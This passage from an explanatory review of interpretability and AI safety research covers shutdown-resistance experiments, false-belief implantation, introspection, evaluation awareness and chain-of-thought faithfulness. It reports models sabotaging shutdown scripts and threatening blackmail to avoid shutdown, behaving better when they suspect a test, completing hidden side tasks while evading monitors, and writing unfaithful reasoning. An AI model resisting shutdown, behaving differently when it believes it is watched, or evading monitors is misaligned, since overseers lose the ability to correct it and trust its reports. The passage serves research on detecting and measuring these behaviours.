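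These models might have a survival drive, or they might have been trying to finish the maths, which the user had also asked for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the set-up to find out in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, working mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to call a command repeatedly to receive its tasks and then submit all its answers. On the third call, it learned that the next call would shut it down. If it complied and made that call, it would be unable to submit its answers.

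The team varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clarification that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and that the model should keep calling the command | 100% |
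| The same clarification, plus news that a wipe will erase the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted any next step other than the instructed one as non-compliance, including looking through the files or trying to submit early, so the low figure in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini usually sabotaged the shutdown. Some behaviour after a warning was more troubling, such as attempts to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

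The idea for the clarified instructions came from Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever the model failed to comply after a warning, it had written that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. Sometimes it made no call because it thought that doing nothing was how to accept shutdown. The clarified instructions removed both misunderstandings. They also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

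A survival drive should make a model resist more as the stakes rise, so the threat of replacement was the most direct test of one. The absence of resistance counts against a strong drive, but Gemini may not have believed the threat, in which case it had no reason to protect itself. The team had a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning in the non-compliant runs, and people checked a sample of its verdicts. Gemini had considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of those runs, and in 89% in the version with a warning. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

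Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions didn't always eliminate resistance. According to Thorstad, telling models to comply lowered the rate of resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. An instruction giving shutdown priority over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written. The team concluded that behaviour in this environment depends too heavily on wording to reveal a mild preference for survival, if there is one. It regards the results as evidence of accident risk, where ambiguous instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

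The investigators got this evidence by reading Gemini's reasoning text, forming a hypothesis and testing it with changed prompts, not by examining the model's internals. An outside researcher could have done the same. The case is evidence that it is useful to ask why a model misbehaves and to test rival explanations, but it doesn't support any interpretability technique. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that this was an easier problem than catching a scheming model. A model hiding its aims would have good reason to keep them out of its chain of thought, so researchers might need to look at its activations.

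One commenter on the investigation raised a serious objection to its conclusion, arguing that the model had noticed that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and had acted on that, as the threat model predicts. The commenter added that the clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might serve some goal. Another commenter replied that protecting one assigned task is different from acquiring a general tendency towards self-preservation through training, and that the first is enough to explain the results. The first commenter saw no sharp difference, since a model that thought harder would realise that staying on helps with many tasks.

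The two commenters largely agree about what happened but disagree about what the threat model assumes. The experiments weaken the case for an innate survival drive, but they do little to weaken the broader argument, which requires only that a model pursue some goal and recognize obstacles to it. A more informative experiment would give the model a goal through fine-tuning, so that the conflict didn't come from two instructions in the same prompt.

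### Whether models believe what training teaches them

People who reason about alignment often assume that concepts from human psychology, such as "goal", "intent" and "belief", apply to models, and Google DeepMind suggests testing this assumption. Whether models have beliefs matters because many threat models concern an AI system that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, which requires it to hold some view of its situation and act on it. Researchers also implant false beliefs in models to simulate situations they can't create for real, which works only if the models accept those beliefs.

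In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure how deeply a model believes something by whether the belief affects related tasks, survives challenge, and has internal representations like those of things the model already knows. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three ways of implanting a fact: using a persuasive prompt, editing particular facts in the network, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treat the fact as true.

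Slocum and colleagues gave models false facts, either in a prompt or by training them on synthetic documents. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both methods produced answers that fitted the false temperature. But when the researchers told the models to reason from first principles, or had another model argue with them over four turns, the prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it. Letting a second document-trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

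They then used probes to examine the models' internal activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted facts as true, including those that came from a prompt, so they suggested belief even in models that abandoned the claim when challenged. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects, and tested them on the last one. These probes could tell most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They failed on the most plausible facts implanted with documents, namely all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

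A probe may pick out a false fact even when the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues analysed one of the stricter probes with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' style.

Belief in the model was also less consistent across tasks than the everyday word implies. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A threat model that depends on an AI system believing it is unobserved therefore needs to specify which of the system's decisions that belief would affect.

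### Whether models can report their own states

If a model could accurately report its aims, people might learn a great deal by asking. But models are trained on human writing full of descriptions of inner life, so a fluent self-description may be an invention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for genuine introspection. The report must be accurate, and the state it describes must help cause it. That causal influence must be internal, so the model can't be inferring its state from what it has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just producing whatever word the state makes likely.

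Lindsey tested this with concept injection, a form of steering. For each of 50 random words, he computed a vector by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its network, added one of these vectors to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model succeeded only if it reported detecting a thought before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly.

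Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't raise the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence that they didn't simply make the model more agreeable. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's previous answer. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model said the word was intended, which suggests that it was consulting its earlier activations.

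Failures were far more common than successes. After one injection, the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", though "ocean" was the injected concept. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 answers suggested introspection. Given random vectors, the model sometimes reported noticing words such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly.

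Others dispute what the successes mean. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the experiment doesn't distinguish a model observing its own thoughts from one merely noticing that something is abnormal. It cites work by Lederman and Mahowald suggesting that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) present evidence that one open model, Qwen-32B, can do more than detect an anomaly. They measured how much the model's response revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected, and found 0.61 bits, rising to 1.05 after a prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detecting only an anomaly would give zero bits, and perfectly identifying nine equally common concepts would give about 3.2.

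The same prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. Without the prompt, Qwen denied the injection even though its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no information about the state in question.

Tests of natural self-knowledge have also given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. This evidence doesn't justify relying on a model's account of its motives, but it does weaken the assumption that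 self-reports never depend on internal states. Lindsey adds that better introspection could make models more transparent but might also help them deceive.

### Thoughts that a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which internal representations a model can report. They draw a comparison with global workspace theory, a neuroscience proposal that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it from a shared hub, and that most of the brain's processing never reaches this hub.

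Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says now or later. For layer $\ell$ they compute a matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 varied texts, so it reflects what an activation generally makes the model likely to say, regardless of how the model uses it in any one sentence. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that can be built from the directions for a small number of words.

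In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then divided each concept's usual representation into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same magnitude. The effect of swapping the remainder disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

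The model still wrote fluently with its J-space suppressed, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Many hopes of catching a schemer assume that strategic planning must leave traces people can read, and this result bears on that assumption. If planning depends on representations in the J-space, the lens might show it even when the chain of thought doesn't. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that the model never wrote. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

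Deception learned as a habit might not appear in the J-space, since automatic processing continues without it. The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an incomplete approximation. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

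Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the lens to revisit the question of belief. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document was preceded by its fact in a special tag, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the model relied on an unfamiliar fact without citing the tag in 9% of answers before this training and 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

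The trained model might be obeying the tag instead of believing it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but the trained model processed false facts in the tag much as it did true ones. This check became more important after they used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag, because that training rewarded the model for passing something close to their main behavioural test of belief. Good scores on such tests became harder to trust, but the reward did not use the lens. Even so, the lack of words for falsehood shows only that they found no sign of disbelief with this method.

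### Later models and human motives

Thorstad questions how much experiments on present models can support fears about later ones. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. In one test, Claude 4 threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Thorstad also thinks few people would dispute that some future systems will resist without substantial intervention. But he thinks this is weak support for the claim that systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. Palisade tested only one task, which involved no serious harm, and when models were instructed to comply, resistance remained common mainly in Grok 4. Many goals would also suffer in a catastrophe, so a system pursuing them might have reason to accept shutdown.

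The same caution applies to reassuring results. The critic of Google DeepMind's investigation expects longer training on extended tasks to strengthen the kind of reasoning that leads models to resist shutdown. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance is weak evidence that its successors will comply. Introspective ability may also change in later models. The two most capable models that Lindsey tested did best, but performance among the others didn't closely follow capability, and base models did no better than chance. Researchers need further tests to learn whether a finding transfers to another model. These findings are most useful to a threat model when they show which conditions produced the behaviour, because researchers can then check whether those conditions still hold in a new model.

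People can also read human motives into a model's internals. When "panic" appears in the Jacobian lens, it means that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word. The same reading might appear when a model writes a story about a frightened character, so it doesn't show that the model is afraid. The names of persona features can mislead in a similar way, since researchers choose them after reading examples. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache examined the comparison with the brain in a draft of the paper, which Anthropic revised partly in response to their questions.

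Interventions offer some protection against misleading labels. If removing a representation changes a decision, the representation probably contributed to it, whatever researchers call it. They still wouldn't know whether the model had a motive of its own or was playing a role that the prompt suggested. To look for a difference, they could present the same threat to a model once as its own situation and once as a character's, then compare the internal representations and the actions that follow.

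## Checking whether other safety methods measure what they should

Most of what developers know about a model's safety comes from methods that don't examine its internals. They record what the model does in test situations, or they read the chain of thought it writes while it works. Test results are informative only if the model would act the same way in real use, and a chain of thought is informative only if it reflects the reasoning behind the answer. Researchers who study a model's internals can sometimes show that one of these conditions doesn't hold, even when they understand little else about the model.

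Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, undermines the first assumption. The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The perfect score of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers publish a safety report called a system card when they release a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test made of 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, an AI assistant has shared a company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan may soon uncover this, but the assistant could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

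Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80% of its answers it said the situation looked like a test. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after saying this, so the model might behave worse in real use. Scoring only the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion would have solved this problem only if the model always mentioned its suspicions.

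Researchers used model diffing to look for signs that Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of an early version of the model and compared that version with the final one. On tests of misalignment, several of the features whose activity increased the most were related to fake or fictional material. One was active on false statements and made-up terms, another on machine-generated text, and a third on discussions of AI safety. For the honeypot tests, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase.

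A second comparison used the scores, called logits, that a model gives to each possible next token. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Here $z$ is the logits and $\alpha$ sets the amount of exaggeration. Suspicion of a test appeared more often in the amplified model's answers, and earlier. In one scenario it appeared only in the amplified model's answers, which suggests that the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had some tendency toward suspicion that was too weak to show in its text.

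To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers inhibited it by steering. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations: ten features from the autoencoder and four directions derived from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against one direction at a time, at every token, and adjusted the strength to get the largest visible effect without making the answers incoherent.

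| Test | Answers voicing suspicion, normal model | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, awareness inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is correct, but it is the highest result from 14 directions on one of several tests, at a strength chosen to produce large effects. Many of the other results are close to zero. The figure is therefore not the model's actual rate of misbehavior, though people often retell the case that way. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a direction that produced one or two misaligned actions adds little evidence.

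Even at its worst, the steered Sonnet 4.5 took misaligned actions less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took them in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios without any steering. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering, and in some cases it did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement during training and that the rest is genuine.

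The researchers also found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive them. None of the features that grew during training concerned deception or secrecy, although Anthropic warns that its search was far from conclusive. It suspects that recognising a test prompts the model to draw on its ethical principles. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. In one longer scenario, it managed a mine and kept maximising production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers. The unsteered model had called the scenario a test and refused to take part.

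A harmless mechanism can still make a test misleading. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

### Whether the steering itself caused the misbehaviour

Steering can push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Perhaps any strong enough push makes a model careless, in which case the misaligned actions would not be evidence about evaluation awareness. Anthropic tested this by steering Sonnet 4.5 along ten random autoencoder features, with vectors the same length as those for the chosen features. The random features reduced voiced suspicion less and produced no misaligned actions. In longer tests, where another model acted as an auditor over several turns, the strongest effects of the chosen directions also clearly exceeded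 those of random ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but ten random features is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions, ten random draws would include none of them about 6% of the time. The control also matched only the directions from the autoencoder. The four vectors from contrasting prompts had different lengths, so the random features are a less exact comparison for them.

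In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much random controls can establish in general. They steered the open model Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and compared the effect with that of 320 random directions. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so they adjusted the lengths until every vector changed the model's answers to neutral prompts by the same amount.

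The sycophancy vector had a larger effect than all 320 random directions. However, activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any direction of interest. The comparison therefore shows only that the sycophancy vector is not arbitrary. A vector for some related concept might also have had a larger effect than the random directions, so the effect may not come from sycophancy itself.

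Luo and colleagues therefore tried a harder comparison. They had built the sycophancy vector by averaging the differences in activations between paired examples. They now built new vectors from the same pairs, after flipping a coin to decide the direction of each difference:

$$v_{\text{flipped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Four of the 320 flipped vectors had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector failed the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. But all four pointed in much the same direction as the real vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 a perpendicular one. Flipped vectors could therefore be too similar to the real one to be an informative comparison, although random directions had been too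 easy a comparison.

Anthropic's control falls between the two. Its random features are directions that an autoencoder learned from the model's activations, so they should be a more demanding control than arbitrary directions, though Luo and colleagues did not test controls of this kind. A closer control for the contrast vectors would use pairs of prompts that differ in some way unrelated to testing, such as whether they describe a scenario as long or short. The resulting vectors would also disturb the model as much as the contrast vectors do.

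Random controls leave two further doubts. First, steering may have weakened the model's reasoning. In the scenario about the students, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for misaligned actions in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that weakened reasoning could explain this, or that the model may have been taking every available action without considering the ethics. Second, a direction labelled "fictional" might also carry some information about ethics, in which case subtracting it would remove some of the model's good conduct along with its suspicion. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

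Another experiment shows why such labels need care. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming increased its evaluation awareness, and that steering it with features related to sycophancy increased it by a similar amount. A researcher who tried only the scheming features might conclude that models notice tests because they scheme. The sycophancy result suggests that models might also notice tests because they are trying to work out what people expect.

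Observations of an unsteered model avoid all these problems. Anthropic sampled 1,000 answers to the honeypots from the early version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes misbehaved without steering. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted slightly better than chance which ones would be misaligned. Activations from the prompts alone were even weaker predictors. This supports the claim that unvoiced recognition of a test affects an unsteered model's behaviour, but only as a small part of the explanation.

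Researchers can also check the steering technique on models whose reaction to tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several models to act differently in evaluations for this purpose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that tends to produce a particular marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate of the marker close to zero on every dataset. Steering was less effective. If that is also true of production models, a model that continues to behave well when steered may still be recognising the test.

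In the same experiment, telling the model it was deployed worked much less well than telling it it was not in an evaluation. A deployed model can still be in an evaluation, so the statement may not have changed the model's view of whether it was being tested. Anthropic's contrast between testing and conversation has a similar weakness, because the honeypots contain no conversation with a user. Prompts may be better at removing suspicion from a model that trusts them, but a more capable model might treat being told it isn't in a test as further evidence that it is.

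### Evidence about the model or about the test

The results of the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 can be used either for direct verification or as an indirect contribution. Anthropic examined the model before release to help judge whether it was safe, and believes this was the first such audit of a leading language model to use the model's internals. Treating the highest result as the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use would be an attempt at direct verification. That would work only if steering reproduced the model's behaviour in real conditions, which nobody has shown.

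Discrediting the perfect score requires much less, because the researchers needed to show only that it depended partly on the model recognising the test. That gives developers reason to make the test more realistic or rely on it less, whether the rate without that recognition would be 2% or 20%. Used this way, the finding changes how people treat the test but certifies nothing about the model. Anthropic used it this way when it recommended more realistic tests, but it also took some reassurance about the model from the fact that the steered version still compared well with earlier models.

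The model voiced suspicion in most of its honeypot answers, so part of the problem was visible without examining its internals. Interpretability added evidence about answers in which it voiced none. In the scenario about the students, the normal model did not mention a test when it refused to delete the files, but steering against a direction for testing reversed its decision. A researcher reading only the original transcript would have had no reason to discount the refusal.

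Anthropic soon withheld the full results of another compromised test, this time of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model often said it was being tested. The scenarios were variations on only three stories, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise them even when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. The model's remarks were enough to prompt this decision, but the work on Sonnet 4.5 had made Anthropic's inference about unspoken recognition more credible.

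### Evaluation awareness in later models

Anthropic has repeated the steering experiment on later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, inhibiting evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an application's developer, and had limited effects otherwise. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, both in tests and in real use. If so, steering removes a working safeguard and makes the model appear less safe than it is.

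hugobowne's summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a similar pattern for Claude Mythos Preview. Steering increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Across these models, steering seems to affect how readily a model helps with a harmful request more than whether it pursues harmful aims.

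Models' awareness of being tested has become more common. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of tests significantly more than earlier models and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness and did not always voice it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

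Other developers' models show some of the same signs. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a real user and one announcing an AI evaluator, and tested whether it could distinguish real conversations from questions from an honesty benchmark. When a real conversation and a benchmark question were paired at random, the probe at the best layer of every model scored the benchmark question as more test-like more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

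The models rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, and a second model, acting as judge, found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The prompts the probe scored as most test-like were not reliably the ones that led a model to mention a test. Correlations stayed below 0.19, and for most of the models they were no better than those from random directions. With so few positive cases, a moderate relationship would have been hard to detect. The probe may also respond partly to style, since benchmark questions and ordinary conversations differ in many ways.

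Even so, steering three of the models towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction made them mention tests more often, so the direction has some influence on what they write. In two models whose developer had released versions from several stages of training, the distinction between tests and conversations was present before any training as an assistant, and fine-tuning on example answers made it clearer. Developers may therefore have trouble preventing evaluation awareness by changing only the later stages of training.

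Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. The evaluator based that decision on the model's text. If a model recognises tests silently, an evaluator who counts only such remarks could wrongly conclude that the tests are reliable.

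Anthropic now uses interpretability to look for this unspoken awareness of being tested. An AI investigator with access to a model's internals reviews transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator connected the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

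As cheema objects, these percentages don't measure how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise accept, which makes it look safer than it is. It might also play along with a scenario because it believes nobody can get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how to adjust the other results.

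The same post distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving consistently whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow the model to say that it suspects a test but encourage it to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this reliably, its test results would not be misleading even if it recognised every test. Steering experiments could help measure progress towards this, since inhibiting awareness should not change an invariant model's behaviour. But finding no change would be convincing only if the steering had been shown to alter the model's belief about whether it was being tested.

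Developers can also make tests more realistic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects this to help for a while, but thinks it will probably fail as models get better at recognising tests. Steering has different weaknesses, so the team thinks it could keep tests somewhat useful even after a model has learned to recognise them.

### Comparing stated reasoning with computation

Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal plans that aren't apparent from its actions. Anthropic measured how useful this is in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could read Sonnet 4.5's extended reasoning, the model succeeded in about 1.5% of attempts, and Anthropic attributes these successes to mistakes by the monitor. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the success rate was 43%, which shows that the monitor depended heavily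 on the model writing down what it was doing.

Such a monitor is unreliable if the model's written reasoning is not what determines its actions. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it accurately reflects the computation behind an answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested faithfulness with circuit tracing, a method for following how a network produces a single answer. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute built from sparse features, then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They used these contributions to draw a graph of the steps that apparently led to the answer. They could then suppress some of the features in the original model and check whether the answer changed as they would expect from the graph.

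In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 must give a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in schools.

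The model's explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but the model didn't add them that way. The explanation needn't be a deliberate lie, because the model probably learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to add separately, through training that rewarded it for predicting the right digits. When it explains its answer, it may have no access to the process that produced it.

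The arithmetic example has limited relevance to monitoring because the model gave its explanation after the answer. A monitor usually reads text that a model writes before its answer and can use to reach it. In a more relevant example from the same paper, the researchers gave the model a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate internally, and mentioned an answer they claimed to have worked out by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and arrived at the same answer. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to choose a value for the cosine that would produce it.

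Someone reading only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation and missed the influence of the hint. When the problem required an easy square root instead, the written reasoning was faithful, and the graph contained the step that the model had written down. These are a few selected examples from one model, so they show that unfaithful reasoning occurs but not how often. The researchers also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the method captured only part of the computation.

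### Training choices and monitorability

A chain of thought can be incomplete or imperfectly faithful and still be monitorable, meaning that it reveals enough for a monitor to catch dangerous behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that current models offer a valuable but fragile opportunity for this kind of oversight.

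Its main argument is based on the fixed number of layers in a transformer, which limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence before it produces the next token. On a hard enough task, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the chain of thought becomes its working memory. This makes it difficult for the model to keep a complicated plan out of the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and the text doesn't have to match the computation.

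The circuit-tracing results fit this distinction. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two small numbers without writing anything, so it didn't need its explanation to get the answer. In the cosine problem, the model couldn't calculate the answer even with written steps, but it could get the answer from the hint. These examples show that a plausible explanation is not evidence of faithfulness, and that developers should check monitors on tasks where the model needs its chain of thought. They don't show that models can hide long plans on tasks that require written reasoning. However, a dangerous action that takes little reasoning, such as approving a bad piece of code, might leave no useful trace in the chain of thought.

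Korbak and colleagues identify several training choices that could reduce monitorability. If developers reward only final answers, a model may gradually adopt shorthand that people can't read. If they reward reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable text while its computation stays the same. For example, Smith and colleagues discuss a loan-application model that stopped mentioning nationality but kept favouring the same applicants. Researchers using circuit tracing also found text and computation diverging in a model that nobody had trained to conceal anything, which makes the general risk more credible.

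The position paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. For instance, a developer might release an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. Following these recommendations requires a measurement that remains valid even when the model's reasoning looks reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it had no good method for deciding when and how much to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

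The reasoning of some newer models appears to be getting harder to monitor. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning text could be faithful or misleading regardless of how easy it is to read, so developers need to measure faithfulness and readability separately.

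Google DeepMind's team considers chain-of-thought monitoring surprisingly helpful, especially for the most complex tasks. It suggests that interpretability researchers develop better measures of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored and study which changes in training make monitoring harder. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalising suspicious reasoning in only one, and then compare each copy's written reasoning with the internal features that influence its actions. If the penalised copy's reasoning looked more innocent but the same features still drove its behaviour, the penalty would have made the monitor less reliable without improving the model.

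Models that reason in activations and write no text until they have finished would be a larger change. The team thinks the field may eventually adopt such designs because activations can carry much more information than words. It also thinks adopting them would break chain-of-thought monitoring. Interpretability researchers might then have to translate the hidden reasoning into ordinary language. It is unclear which current designs resemble the ones developers will eventually use, so a translation method that works today may not work on future models.

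## Predicting the behaviour of later models

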